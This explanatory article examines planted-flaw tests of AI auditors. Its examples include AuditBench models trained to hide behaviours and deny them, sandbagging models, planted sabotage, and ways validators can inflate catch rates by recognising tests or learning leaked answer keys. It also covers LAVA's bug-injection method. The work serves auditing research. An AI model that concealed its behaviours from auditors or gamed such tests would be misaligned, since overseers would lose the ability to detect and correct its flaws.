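# Goodhart pressure and collusion in planted-flaw tests of AI validators

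## How a planted-flaw test of an AI validator works

A planted-flaw test measures how well a validator finds flaws in AI systems. A validator is a person, firm or AI agent that examines a system on someone else's behalf. The tester plants a known flaw in a system, gives the system to the validator, and checks whether the validator's report names the flaw. The validator's catch rate is the share of planted flaws it finds.

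*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of the leading AI companies, calls for auditors with deep expertise and no commercial or political ties, who can set their own metrics and criteria instead of checking the ones a company has picked. People who buy or rely on an audit would still need a way to tell which auditors are good at the work. A catch rate, the share of planted flaws an auditor finds, could help. But once contracts or licences depend on it, validators have a reason to raise it in the easiest ways, some of which don't make them any better at finding real flaws. Testers can respond by disguising tests as ordinary work, rotating the people who design the flaws, or having an adversary generate the flaws.

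### The missing track record

Banks can judge their forecasts more easily. A bank sorts its borrowers into grades, estimates each grade's probability of default, and later counts the borrowers who default. The Basel Committee (2022), which sets international standards for banks, requires those that use their own risk estimates to compare realised default rates with the estimated probabilities for each grade at least once a year, using data that ideally cover one or more complete business cycles. If defaults keep exceeding the estimates, the bank must raise the estimates. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls such comparisons "outcomes analysis" and recommends them in particular for models that rely on expert judgment, as a way to evaluate that judgment. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI on the ground that they are novel and changing fast.

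An AI validator's product is also an expert judgment about which flaws, if any, it found in a system. But there are seldom outcomes to score that judgment against, because the harms in question are rare or must never happen. When a validator clears a system and nothing goes wrong, the validator may have been careful, the system may already have been sound, or it may have a flaw that conditions have not yet triggered.

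A record without failures is weak evidence that a validator is careful. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a thousand of the systems a careless validator clears fails badly each year, compared with one in ten thousand for a careful validator. If each has 50 cleared systems in use for ten years, the careful validator has about a 95% chance of a spotless record, and the careless one has about a 61% chance. Ten years of waiting therefore does little to tell them apart, and the failures that would do so are the harm the client hired a validator to prevent.

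Planting a flaw supplies the missing outcomes. The tester knows of at least one flaw in the system because the tester put it there.

### The roles, and where the design came from

Designers, often called the red team, choose and plant the flaws. The validators being tested, or blue team, search for the flaws without knowing which ones were planted. A referee enforces the rules and judges the findings.

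In March 2025, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues) brought the design to language models. A red team at the AI company Anthropic secretly trained a model to do whatever it believed would be rated highly by reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Four blue teams then investigated the model. The three teams with access to the training data found the hidden objective, the fastest after 90 minutes of one researcher's work. The fourth team could only query the model and failed after more than 70 researcher-hours. Later versions include the game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) and *AuditBench* (2026), a set of language models with planted hidden behaviours for testing auditing techniques.

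### The parts of a test, in order

A more recent test is easier to follow because a program did nearly all of the planting and judging. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested whether OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra could find errors planted in models that predict how stroke patients will fare.

The test starts with clean systems, which contain no planted flaws. Liu and Yang trained eight of them on records from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients in 36 countries. They used four kinds of model, from logistic regression to a neural network, and two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. Even a clean model has faults, because training on real patient data introduces noise and quirks. These make a planted error harder to distinguish and the test more realistic.

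The validator also receives some clean systems, because otherwise it could call every system flawed and never be wrong. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) similarly tells a blind AI auditor, in its prompt, that the model under examination may have one inserted behaviour or none, and gives it no list of candidates.

Next come the planted flaws. Each of the clinical models computes a patient's log-odds $f(x)$, the logarithm of the probability of the bad outcome divided by the probability of escaping it. Liu and Yang planted a flaw by adding a function to that output, so that the flawed copy computes $f'(x) = f(x) + \delta(x)$. They drew the flaws from three families, a flaw family being a group of flaws that share a kind of harm or a way of being planted:

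- In the subgroup family, $\delta = -1$ for patients who meet two or three conditions at once, for example women with a particular loss of vision. A patient in the group whose risk the clean model puts at 50% comes out at 27%.
- In the reversal family, $\delta(x) = -2(f(x) - f(x_{\text{ref}}))$, where $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the same patient with one established risk factor set to a reference value. Substituting gives $f'(x) = f(x_{\text{ref}}) - (f(x) - f(x_{\text{ref}}))$, so the model now subtracts whatever the factor used to add.
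- In the step family, $\delta$ is $+1$ or $-1$ above an arbitrary cut point in age, blood pressure or hours since the stroke. In one copy the predicted risk jumps for everyone over 69.

Each clean model yielded three flawed copies, one per family. That made 24 flawed models and 32 in all.

A flaw of this sort is present by construction, although one reversal had to be redrawn because the chosen factor had almost no effect to reverse. With language models, designers usually plant a behaviour by further training, which may fail. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a preregistered check of 13 AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Seven passed. A validator who found nothing in one of the other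 six might lose a point for a correct answer, so designers need to verify the answer key before scoring validators.

The answer key records which system carries which flaw. Sealing it keeps the validator from reading it and the designers from changing it after they see the replies. Liu and Yang gave the 32 models random identifiers and committed the key to a repository that logs the time of every entry, a week before the first run. The repository was private, which is weaker than a public registration. They also had to keep the test software from revealing the key. GPT-6 Astra used a calculator tool that returned a model's predictions, and a review before the first run showed that the tool's error messages exposed the layer of code that added the flaw. They fixed this, kept a record of every tool call and searched the record for attempts to look inside the tool. They found none in the 1,219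 calls from the main runs.

Then the validator examines the systems and writes its report. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times in separate sessions, for a total of 96 runs with a median length of 16 minutes. The prompt never mentioned planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra had to describe what each model computes and list the model's problems, and it could return an empty list. But the prompt defined a problem as one of the three flaw families: an effect that contradicts medical knowledge, a group of patients whose predicted risk differs from what their other inputs imply, or an abrupt step with no clinical basis.

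A judging rule turns the report into hits and misses. Someone has to decide how closely a description must match the planted flaw, which leaves room for discretion. Liu and Yang fixed their rules before any run. A reported subgroup was a hit if the patients it shared with the planted group made up at least half of all the patients in either group, and if the reported shift was at least half of the planted one. For a reversal, the validator had to name the factor. For a step, it had to name the input, get the direction right and place the cut within 10% of the input's range. In the study by Marks and colleagues, the reports were free-form explanations, and the red team also acted as referee. It accepted a report if it traced the model's behaviour to known errors in reward models and listed more than 90% of the 52 errors that the designers had invented.

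### Catch rate and false alarms

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs on flawed models, a catch rate of 96%. Because the three runs on each model always agreed, Liu and Yang treated the 72 runs as 24 independent observations, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. All three misses were on the same flaw, the smallest of the reversals. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, GPT-6 Astra listed the planted flaw first among the problems it reported.

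A catch rate doesn't account for false alarms, which are reported flaws that are not there, so a validator could raise its rate by reporting everything that looks odd. A test therefore also needs to count false alarms. Liu and Yang had a program check each reported problem against the model's average behaviour, with a minimum size of 0.25 in log-odds. Of the 1,089 reports that could be checked this way, 655 (60%) failed, whereas Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail.

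In 412 of the failures, the reported feature was in the model, in the right direction and at least half as large as stated, but smaller than the 0.25 required to pass the check. Another 79 reports described something the model did for at least 5% of patients but not on average. The remaining 164 reports, 15% of all those checked, described features that were not found in the model. By the definition of a false alarm given above, 15% is closer than 60% to the true false-alarm rate, but it depends on thresholds that Liu and Yang chose after seeing the results. Changing the judging rule can evidently change a validator's false-alarm rate by a factor of four, even when its reports stay the same.

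The validator's results look worse on the clean models. GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on them, and in 11 of those runs the first problem listed was not in the model. In six other runs the first problem passed the check, so the validator had found a real irregularity that nobody had planted. An answer key covers only the flaws its designers planted, so a referee who counts any report outside the key as a false alarm will penalise validators for correct findings.

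### A perfect score from a narrow program

Liu and Yang also wrote a script for the same job that used no language model. It searched for subgroups with an unexplained shift, looked for the largest step in each continuous input, and tested each of ten established risk factors for a reversed effect. The ten came from the list the designers had used to draw the reversals. An early version found no planted subgroups in a trial on simulated outcomes, and Liu and Yang reworked it before the first run. The finished script found all 24 flaws.

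| Flaw family | Runs in which GPT-6 Astra found the flaw | Models in which the script found it |
|---|---|---|
| Under-predicted subgroup | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Reversed risk factor | 21 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Implausible step | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| All | 69 of 72 | 24 of 24 |

The script can detect only the flaws its writers programmed it to check for. It would not flag a model that understated every patient's risk by the same amount. A client who compared only catch rates would choose the script despite this limitation.

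Let $c_k$ be the chance that a validator finds a flaw of family $k$, $w_k$ that family's share of the flaws in the test, and $v_k$ its share of the flaws in real systems. The catch rate estimates $\sum_k w_k c_k$, but the client cares about $\sum_k v_k c_k$. For the script, $c_k$ is close to 1 in three families and 0 in most others, so its catch rate is 100%, but its value to the client is roughly the share of real flaws that belong to those three families, which nobody knows.

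GPT-6 Astra deserves somewhat more credit for its 96%, because it had no search procedure and had to supply the medical knowledge itself. But its prompt also named the three families of flaw, and Liu and Yang acknowledge that their study does not show what a language model finds when it isn't told what kinds of flaw to look for. Their result is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra can find large flaws of announced kinds in small clinical models, but weak evidence about auditing in general.

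### What happens when the score earns rewards

Nobody in that study stood to gain from a high catch rate. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops tracking what it was meant to measure once people are rewarded for it. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart made the narrower claim that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control.

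Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. The simplest, regressional, requires no bad behaviour. If a metric equals the goal plus noise, selecting the highest score also selects for noise. For example, if ten validators each find 80% of flaws and each is tested on 24, the best of them will catch about 22 on average, or 92%, and the excess over 80% is luck. In the extremal variant, selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. In the causal variant, the party in charge intervenes in a way that breaks that relationship.

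The adversarial variant matters most for validators. In this variant, an agent causes the collapse, and its goals differ from those of the regulator, the party that relies on the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant describe how rewards can lead to this. When the regulator rewards the agent based on the metric, the agent adds the metric to its existing goal. It then looks for another cause of the metric, one the regulator ignored because it used to stay constant, and manipulates it. They call this a cobra effect, after a story from colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

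*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law from a strong one, in which maximizing the metric harms the goal. Only a very weak form appears when the discrepancy between metric and goal follows a normal distribution, but the strong form can appear when extreme discrepancies are more common. For validators, the weak form would mean that the catch rate no longer helps distinguish good validators from bad ones. Under the strong form, validators would get worse at finding real flaws as their scores went up, for instance because they stopped looking for anything the tests leave out.

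A validator can affect three ignored causes. One is specialization, a shift of skill and effort towards the flaw families in the tests and away from others. In the notation above, $c_k$ rises where $w_k$ is large and falls elsewhere. The script is the limiting case; in good faith, its writers improved it until it found the flaws they knew about.

A validator can also learn to recognize the test. Planting a flaw may leave a trace that a natural flaw would not have, and a validator that spots the trace can find the flaw without understanding it. The error messages that Liu and Yang repaired would have been such a trace. Even a validator that recognizes a test without knowing where the flaw is can work harder on it than on real jobs.

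The remaining route is leaked information. The answer key, or just the list of flaw families, may reach the validator through someone who knows it, such as a colleague who used to design tests. GPT-6 Astra had no network access and began each session afresh, which prevented most such leaks during the test. Liu and Yang have since published the audited models and the key, so a language model trained next year may have both in its training data.

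## How validators come to specialize in the flaws that testers plant

A validator can specialize without recognizing a test or hearing from anyone who designed one.

### The test score and the real detection rate

From here on, $d_k$, $p_k$ and $q_k$ replace the $c_k$, $w_k$ and $v_k$ used above: the chance of finding a flaw of family $k$, the family's share of planted flaws, and its share of real ones. The catch rate and the rate that matters to the client are then:

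$$\text{test score} = \sum_k p_k d_k \qquad\qquad \text{real detection rate} = \sum_k q_k d_k$$

Suppose testers mostly plant biased advice because it is easy to plant, and rarely plant failures that appear only late in a long task, although such failures make up half of all real flaws (an invented figure). A validator that starts out equally good at detecting every kind of flaw then comes to specialize in detecting biased advice.

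| Flaw family | Share of planted flaws ($p_k$) | Share of real flaws ($q_k$) | Chance of finding it, before | Chance of finding it, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased advice | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Hidden triggers | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Failures in long tasks | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| **Test score** | | | 0.60 | 0.845 |
| **Real detection rate** | | | 0.60 | 0.485 |

The score rises by 24.5 percentage points while the validator finds fewer of the flaws its clients actually have. A generalist's two rates are equal because the shares don't matter when every $d_k$ is the same.

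An inflated score doesn't necessarily mean the client is worse off. If the validator had reached 0.95 on biased advice and stayed at 0.60 elsewhere, its score would be 0.88 and its real rate 0.705. The client would get less than the score suggests, but more than before. The harm in the table comes from the validator getting worse elsewhere, especially in long tasks.

### Effort follows the reward

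The validator gains from this trade because one more percentage point of detection adds 0.80 points to its score in biased advice but only 0.05 in long tasks. The client benefits more from improvement in long tasks, where the extra percentage point is worth 0.50, compared with 0.30 in biased advice.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model this situation with a worker who chooses how much effort $t_i$ to put into each of several tasks, at a private cost $C(t)$. The employer gains $B(t)$ from the work but observes only noisy signals of it, $x = \mu(t) + \varepsilon$, and pays a wage $\alpha^{T}x + \beta$, a rate for each measured result plus a fixed sum. The worker picks the efforts that maximize expected pay minus private cost. The work's value to the employer affects that choice only through the signals.

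In the version of the model closest to a firm with limited staff hours, the worker's cost depends only on total effort, $t_1 + \dots + t_n$. Every task is equally burdensome per hour, so the worker spends each hour where it earns the most. If a measured task pays anything for additional effort, a task that the employer cannot measure gets no effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate this with the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores, where critics expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the basic skills on the exam.

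They consider a building contractor whose punctuality the homeowner can measure but whose care the homeowner can't, on a job that is worthless without care. The best contract pays a fixed fee with no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. The proof assumes that people will do some work without extra pay. On a fixed fee, the contractor has no reason to prefer one task to another and is willing to divide the time as the homeowner asks.

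A fixed fee for each audit would remove validators' incentive to specialize in planted flaws, but only if nobody used catch rates to decide whom to hire next, which is their main purpose. Validators can also specialize without anyone at the firm acting in bad faith. A manager who plans next year's training by reviewing the planted flaws the team missed will schedule lessons on the kinds of flaws that testers like to plant, and will probably think of this as learning from mistakes.

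### Tools fit the models at hand

Validators also rely on software, and its developers need models with known flaws to test it on. Few real flaws come with a reliable answer key, so the developers use planted ones. As a small example, Liu and Yang wrote a script knowing their three kinds of flaw, and it found all 24. Developers of bug-finding software can likewise tune their programs to injected bugs.

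Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, show that such tuning can quickly stop being useful. They trained an introspector, a small add-on meant to make a language model describe what further training has taught it. They trained it on 520 models with planted behaviours and tested it on unseen models from *AuditBench*. By about step 300, the introspector had trained on each model some 18 times and had memorized the set. Its success on the unseen models peaked at about the same point and then fell slightly, although its fit to the training models was nearly perfect. Boëlle and colleagues then made new training models by averaging the weights of pairs of existing ones. This stopped the decline and raised the peak by 4.7 percentage points, a relative gain of 31%, which implies a rise from roughly 15% to 20%.

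The decline was small and came from memorizing particular models rather than from neglecting a family. The experiment therefore supports the modest claim that practice on a fixed set of test models can keep improving results on that set after it has stopped helping elsewhere.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a choice in *Introspection Adapters* that comes closer to specialization between families. They built eight families of models to train a similar add-on. One family was sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. The add-on with the best overall results was trained on six families, without sandbagging, but including sandbagging helped with the concealed sandbaggers from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. None of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench is sandbagging, so a developer whose income depended on AuditBench results would have a sound engineering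 reason to leave that family out, which would make the tool worse at finding sandbagging.

### Clients pick the firms that happen to fit

A market can specialize even if none of its firms changes. Suppose half the firms have always had the "before" profile in the table and the other half have always had the "after" profile, perhaps because their founders came from a field where biased advice was the main worry. If a client gives one firm of each type a separate test with 24 planted flaws, the specialist gets the higher score about 96% of the time. Once clients move all their business to specialists, the average score rises from 0.72 to 0.845 and the average real rate falls from 0.54 to 0.485.

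This resembles the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, in which the winner's score is partly luck. Retesting would reveal luck, but it won't warn the client about a firm whose habits fit the designers' taste, because that firm will score just as well on the next test by the same designers.

The argument is arithmetic, and the size of the effect in practice depends on how unevenly real validators perform across families. AuditBench gives some idea of this unevenness for auditing tools.

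### What AuditBench found

AuditBench consists of 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, made-up citations or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Its designers planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations that revealed the behaviour.

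Many of the resulting models admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the designers added two kinds of training against confession. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from answers from which another model had removed any confession. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and produced models that confessed less. Fourteen behaviours, two planting methods and two kinds of training against confession make 56 models.

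The validator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens and then named ten candidate behaviours. A run counted as a success if any of the ten matched the planted one. The agent worked in 13 configurations, either with ordinary chat alone (the default) or with chat plus one of 12 tools. Each model was run 16 times in each configuration, for a total of more than 11,000 runs.

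Five of the tools read or altered the model's internal activity, and the others used only its inputs and outputs. Those included prefilling, which fixes the first words of the model's reply; user sampling, which has the model write the user's next message; and text completion, which has the model continue raw text with no chat format. Each of these three also had a scaffolded version, in which a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs and returns all the results at once.

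| What the agent could use | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat only (default) | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The 58.0% success rate for scaffolded text completion averages very different results. On document-trained models, the tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs after supervised training against confession and in 82.6% after KTO. The four groups are equal in size, so the overall figure implies a success rate of only about 31% on transcript-trained models. The tool's gains over the default were much smaller on those models and largely disappeared with KTO. On transcript-trained models with KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it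 by more than 2.1 points.

The tool probably does better on behaviours planted with documents because a model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour tends to produce similar text when asked to continue a document. If flaw families are defined by planting method, the tool's score depends heavily on $p_k$. The same tool, tested on the same 14 behaviours, would score about 74% if the tester planted 80% of them with documents and about 42% if the tester planted 20% that way.

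Because full runs are expensive, AuditBench's designers also tuned their tools on 12 models set aside for development. These models covered six behaviours, each planted in both ways. All 12 had supervised training against confession, and none had KTO training. The designers used quick checks of whether a tool's output pointed to the hidden behaviour to choose settings such as how hard to steer a model and how much of a tool's output to discard as noise.

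The tools that use internal activity later beat the default by an average of 6.7 points on document-trained models with supervised training. On KTO models, they fell below the default by 3.5 points when the models were document-trained and 3.8 points when they were transcript-trained. This pattern would be expected from tuning, but KTO models are also harder by design, and AuditBench doesn't separate the two explanations. The published results also include development models. In one of the two cases AuditBench highlights, a tool that breaks internal activity into readable features raised success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, on a behaviour and a type of model that the designers had used for development.

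Further work on a single tool can more than double its score. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that, on document-trained models, the agent found the hidden behaviour in about 83% to 91% of cases with a rebuilt honesty-steering tool, compared with 35% to 39% with AuditBench's version. The improvement may well be general, since it came from a new steering method and new data for finding the honesty direction. But results from document-trained models alone can't show whether it extends to flaws that nobody wrote documents about.

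### Tools are not firms

AuditBench compares tools used by a single agent that wasn't rewarded for success and didn't learn between runs. The agent also used some tools badly. For example, it never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. A firm with experienced staff might get more out of the same tools, or might know when not to use them. AuditBench shows that detection rates can differ enormously between families, which is a precondition for specialization. It doesn't show that any validator's $d_k$ fell in a neglected family because the rewards were for other families.

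So far, the claim that evaluation firms specialize rests on theory and on the behaviour of tools. Direct evidence would have to come from firms that face repeated tests with contracts at stake, and none of these studies follows such a firm. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. In that study, a human and an automated agent applied Anthropic's own pre-release audit to planted models. They identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two benign ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, and a single round of testing can't show how an audit process changes under pressure.

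### Whether practice on one flaw helps with others

The theory itself leaves room for a happier outcome. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best pay rate for a measured task 1 when the employer also wants an unmeasurable task 2. If the measurement is exact, the rate is

$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the employer's gains from a little more effort on each task. $C_{22}$ is how fast the worker's marginal cost of effort on task 2 rises with work on task 2, and $C_{12}$ is how fast it rises with work on task 1. When the tasks compete for the same hours, $C_{12}$ is positive and the employer should reward task 1 less than it is worth, or even penalize it. When work on task 1 makes task 2 easier, $C_{12}$ is negative and the employer should reward task 1 more than it is worth. The right reward for finding planted flaws therefore depends heavily on whether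 learning to find them makes other flaws easier to find.

An agent using Shenoy and colleagues' add-on often identified planted flaws unlike those the add-on had trained on. It named the hidden behaviour in 59% of runs on AuditBench, though the add-on had never trained on anything resembling AuditBench's models. Scaffolded text completion scored about the same, at 58.0%, but the comparison is loose because AuditBench's designers corrected an error in their training data and retrained the affected models. The add-on was also tested on a copy of the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to do what reward models rate highly. With the add-on, the model disclosed 16 of its 52 planted habits, compared with two without it, but never the objective behind them.

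*MechAudit-40* (2026) measures transfer more directly, on the related problem of detecting attacks on a language model from the model's internal activity. Its detector caught 81.1% of attacks when training left out the kind of attack under test, and 78.1% when training left out all five kinds in that attack's category. In both cases, it raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless records. The three-point drop is small, though the detector needed separate calibration for each model. Testers could apply the same method to validators by keeping one family of flaws out of everything the validator can practise on, then comparing its catch rate on that family with its catch rate on other flaws.

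Transfer has limits, however. Before Boëlle and colleagues improved their introspector's training, it gained almost nothing on AuditBench models that combine document training with KTO. Their new method added only 0.36 points on those models, compared with 7.3 points on transcript-trained models with KTO. They suspect that the document-trained KTO models differ too much from anything in the training set. All of this evidence comes from software trained on hundreds of examples. Human auditors may generalize better, but their hours are limited, which is the constraint the multitask model addresses.

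### If planted flaws resembled real ones

A test designer might answer that specialization is harmless, or even desirable, as long as the planted flaws resemble the real ones. The formula supports this. If $p_k = q_k$ for every family, the test score equals the real detection rate whatever the validator's profile, so a validator that raises its score also serves its clients better. Designers can also base planted flaws on real ones. AuditBench includes flattery and the faking of solutions to programming tests, both of which resemble faults that models have developed in ordinary training.

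Nobody knows $q$, because the shortage of real failures that makes planted flaws necessary also makes it hard to estimate what share of real flaws belongs to each family. Records of the flaws that validators have already found don't give these shares, because a family's share of the records depends on $q_k d_k$ rather than on $q_k$ alone. In the example, biased advice would make up 59% of the specialized validator's findings and failures in long tasks would make up 21%, although the true shares are 30% and 50%. Designers who based their next test on those findings would match the true shares more closely than before, but they would still plant too many of the flaws that the validator already finds.

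The way a flaw is planted matters as well as the choice of behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in small language models by seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that each quirk showed up about equally often whatever the method. Success at finding the quirks still varied widely. They also made models by distillation, training a clean model on the outputs of a flawed one. A tool that describes a model's internal activity in words led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models and 16.3% of the time in the distilled ones. When they worked the quirk into the model's normal training, which is probably closer to how real flaws arise, it was often among the hardest to find.

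Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, propose measures of how realistic a planted flaw is, which might help correct for this. The measures include how much general ability the model keeps and how natural its reasoning looks. They predict how well tools recover a flaw, but not in a consistent direction. In some of the models from the study by Szablewski and colleagues, a tool that reads likely words off the model's inner layers recovered quirks more easily when the model had kept more of its general knowledge. In a set of medical models, a planted racial bias was more apparent in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, while a planted gender bias was less apparent in models that had kept more of their conversational ability. Wang and colleagues warn that their measures are themselves open to Goodhart's law if designers optimize for them.

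So the objection is right about a case that no tester can currently verify. AuditBench acknowledges uncertainty about which of its configurations best approximates the difficulty of auditing future models, and it recommends testing tools on many kinds of configuration.

A tester who doesn't know $q$ can still use the separate $d_k$ to find a minimum for the real rate. The real rate is an average of the $d_k$, so it can't fall below the lowest one, provided that every real flaw belongs to a family in the test. In the example, specialization cuts this minimum from 0.60 to 0.20 while the score rises, and publishing the rate for each family would reveal the change immediately. However, the estimated minimum is unreliable if the test contains few flaws from the weakest family. Of 100 flaws planted in the example's proportions, five would be failures in long tasks, and a validator that really finds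 60% of such failures would still catch one or none of the five about 9% of the time. To measure the weakest family well, the tester has to plant far more flaws from that family than those proportions would give.

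## What bug-finding software shows about tuning to injected bugs

Software security researchers have used planted flaws for much longer than AI auditors have. Since 2016, they have injected thousands of bugs into programs, and dozens of tools have competed to find them. Public databases also list enough real bugs to compare with the injected ones.

Most of the tools are fuzzers, programs that feed many unusual inputs to other software to make it fail. A fuzzer typically starts from a valid file, changes parts of it at random and keeps the changes that make the software run new code. When the software crashes, the fuzzer has found a bug.

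### How LAVA injects a bug

In 2016, Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, in *LAVA*, described a system that adds bugs to programs written in C. It works in three steps:

1. LAVA runs the program on an ordinary input and tracks every byte of that input. It looks for bytes that the program reads but hardly uses, so that changing them doesn't affect which code runs.
2. It finds a later point in the same run where the program handles memory, such as a call that copies data to an address.
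3. It adds code that carries the unused bytes to that point and corrupts the address if they equal a particular number, the magic value.

Suppose a program copies data to the address `d`, and `b` holds four unused input bytes. LAVA replaces `d` with `d + (b == 0x6c617661) * b`, where the hexadecimal number encodes the letters "lava". The comparison equals 1 if true and 0 if false, so almost every input leaves the address unchanged. An input with the right four bytes moves the address by about 1.8 billion bytes, and the program crashes. LAVA then compiles the altered program and runs it on such an input to confirm the crash. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues tried 2,000 candidate bugs in each of four programs, and between 10% and 53% worked, depending on the program.

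They also built a test set, LAVA-M, with 2,265 bugs in four small Unix utilities. The utility `who`, which lists logged-in users, contains 2,136 of them. Different types of bug interfered with each other when they shared a program, so every bug in LAVA-M has the simple form above, with one four-byte magic value. A leading fuzzer and a tool that works out inputs by solving equations each had five hours per program. The fuzzer found 16 bugs and the other tool found 27. Together they found 41 different bugs, less than 2% of the total.

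Only two bugs appeared on both lists. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues took this as a sign that their bugs did not favor any one search strategy. They also recommended a variety of triggers for a full evaluation, because the form of a trigger could make bugs easier for certain tools to find.

### How fuzzers came to find nearly all of them

Four bytes can take about 4.3 billion values, too many to guess blindly. But a fuzzer that can detect when a single byte is right needs at most 256 tries per byte, or 1,024 in all. *NEUZZ* (2018), which presents a fuzzer guided by a neural network, describes this solution. For LAVA-M, its developers added a custom compilation step that exposed the programs' magic-value checks byte by byte. The fuzzer Redqueen instead matches input bytes with the values the program compares, and it found all the injected bugs, according to *Building Sound Evaluation Practices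 for Rust-Based Security Frameworks* (2026).

In 2018, another fuzzer, Angora, beat its competitors on LAVA-M by so much that Zeller, Just and Greshake investigated the result in *When Results Are All That Matters* (2019). *Of Bugs and Baselines* (2018), a blog post comparing fuzzers on `who`, had already cautioned against judging bug-finding tools by that program's 2,000-odd bugs. Researchers kept using LAVA-M. In *Fuzzing with Quantitative and Adaptive Hot-Bytes Identification* (2023), a fuzzer called Finch found 61 bugs in a LAVA-M program whose official list has 57, because LAVA-M's designers had left some off the list. In 24 hours on real programs, Finch and Angora each found one previously unknown bug, and the other fuzzers found none.

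### Whether the gains carried over to real bugs

New bugs in well-tested programs are rare, so finding one bug rather than none is weak evidence that a fuzzer is better. A fairer comparison needs real bugs that the tester already knows about. In *Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020) put 118 fixed bugs back into the current versions of seven widely used programs and libraries. They ran seven fuzzers on these bugs and on LAVA-M, repeating each 24-hour run ten times.

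| Fuzzer | Injected bugs found in `who`, of 2,136 | Results on Magma's real bugs |
|---|---|---|
| AFL | 1 | Similar to AFL++ on most programs |
| AFL++ | 819 | Similar to AFL on most programs, best on one |
| honggfuzz | 750 | Among the best two on three programs, best on a fourth |
| MOPT-AFL | 1 | Among the best two on three programs |

A buyer who relied on `who` would have rejected MOPT-AFL, which triggered the most real bugs when Hazimeh and colleagues extended the runs to seven days. The same buyer would have thought AFL++ was hundreds of times better than AFL, the older fuzzer it is based on. AFL++ and honggfuzz scored well on `who` because they have methods for getting past magic values.

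Those methods help with real software too, because real programs also compare inputs with fixed values. One of Magma's real bugs, in a library that reads PNG images, requires an image with a section labelled "eXIF". Most of the fuzzers based on AFL struggled with it, but honggfuzz found it early and consistently, probably because it can satisfy text comparisons piece by piece. Hazimeh and colleagues also attribute honggfuzz's success to its speed, which was at least three times that of the AFL-based fuzzers.

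Part of the gain carried over, but far less than the LAVA-M scores suggested. Evidence that tuning made fuzzers worse at finding real bugs is thinner. *An Empirical Study on Benchmarks of Artificial Software Vulnerabilities* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which Angora found almost all of LAVA's bugs and AFL found fewer, but AFL did better on some real vulnerabilities. Angora and AFL differ in many ways, so tuning to LAVA-M may not be the reason. In Magma, AFL++ was no worse than AFL on most programs. The LAVA-M score became less informative, as in the weak form of Goodhart's law, but there is little sign of the damage that the strong form predicts.

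### New bugs every month

One remedy for an overused test set is to replace it regularly. In May 2018, researchers launched Rode0day, a monthly bug-finding contest with newly injected bugs. Andrew Fasano, one of the organizers, reported in a 2019 talk that they injected thousands of bugs into more than 50 programs and evaluated 35 bug-finders in the contest's first year.

Releasing new bugs each month keeps developers from tuning fuzzers to individual bugs. But the organizers made most of the bugs with versions of LAVA, so a method that worked on one month's bugs could work on the next month's. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2021) measured how well this approach worked by running eight fuzzers on 20 targets, 16 from Rode0day and four from LAVA-M, for a total of 83.5 years of processor time.

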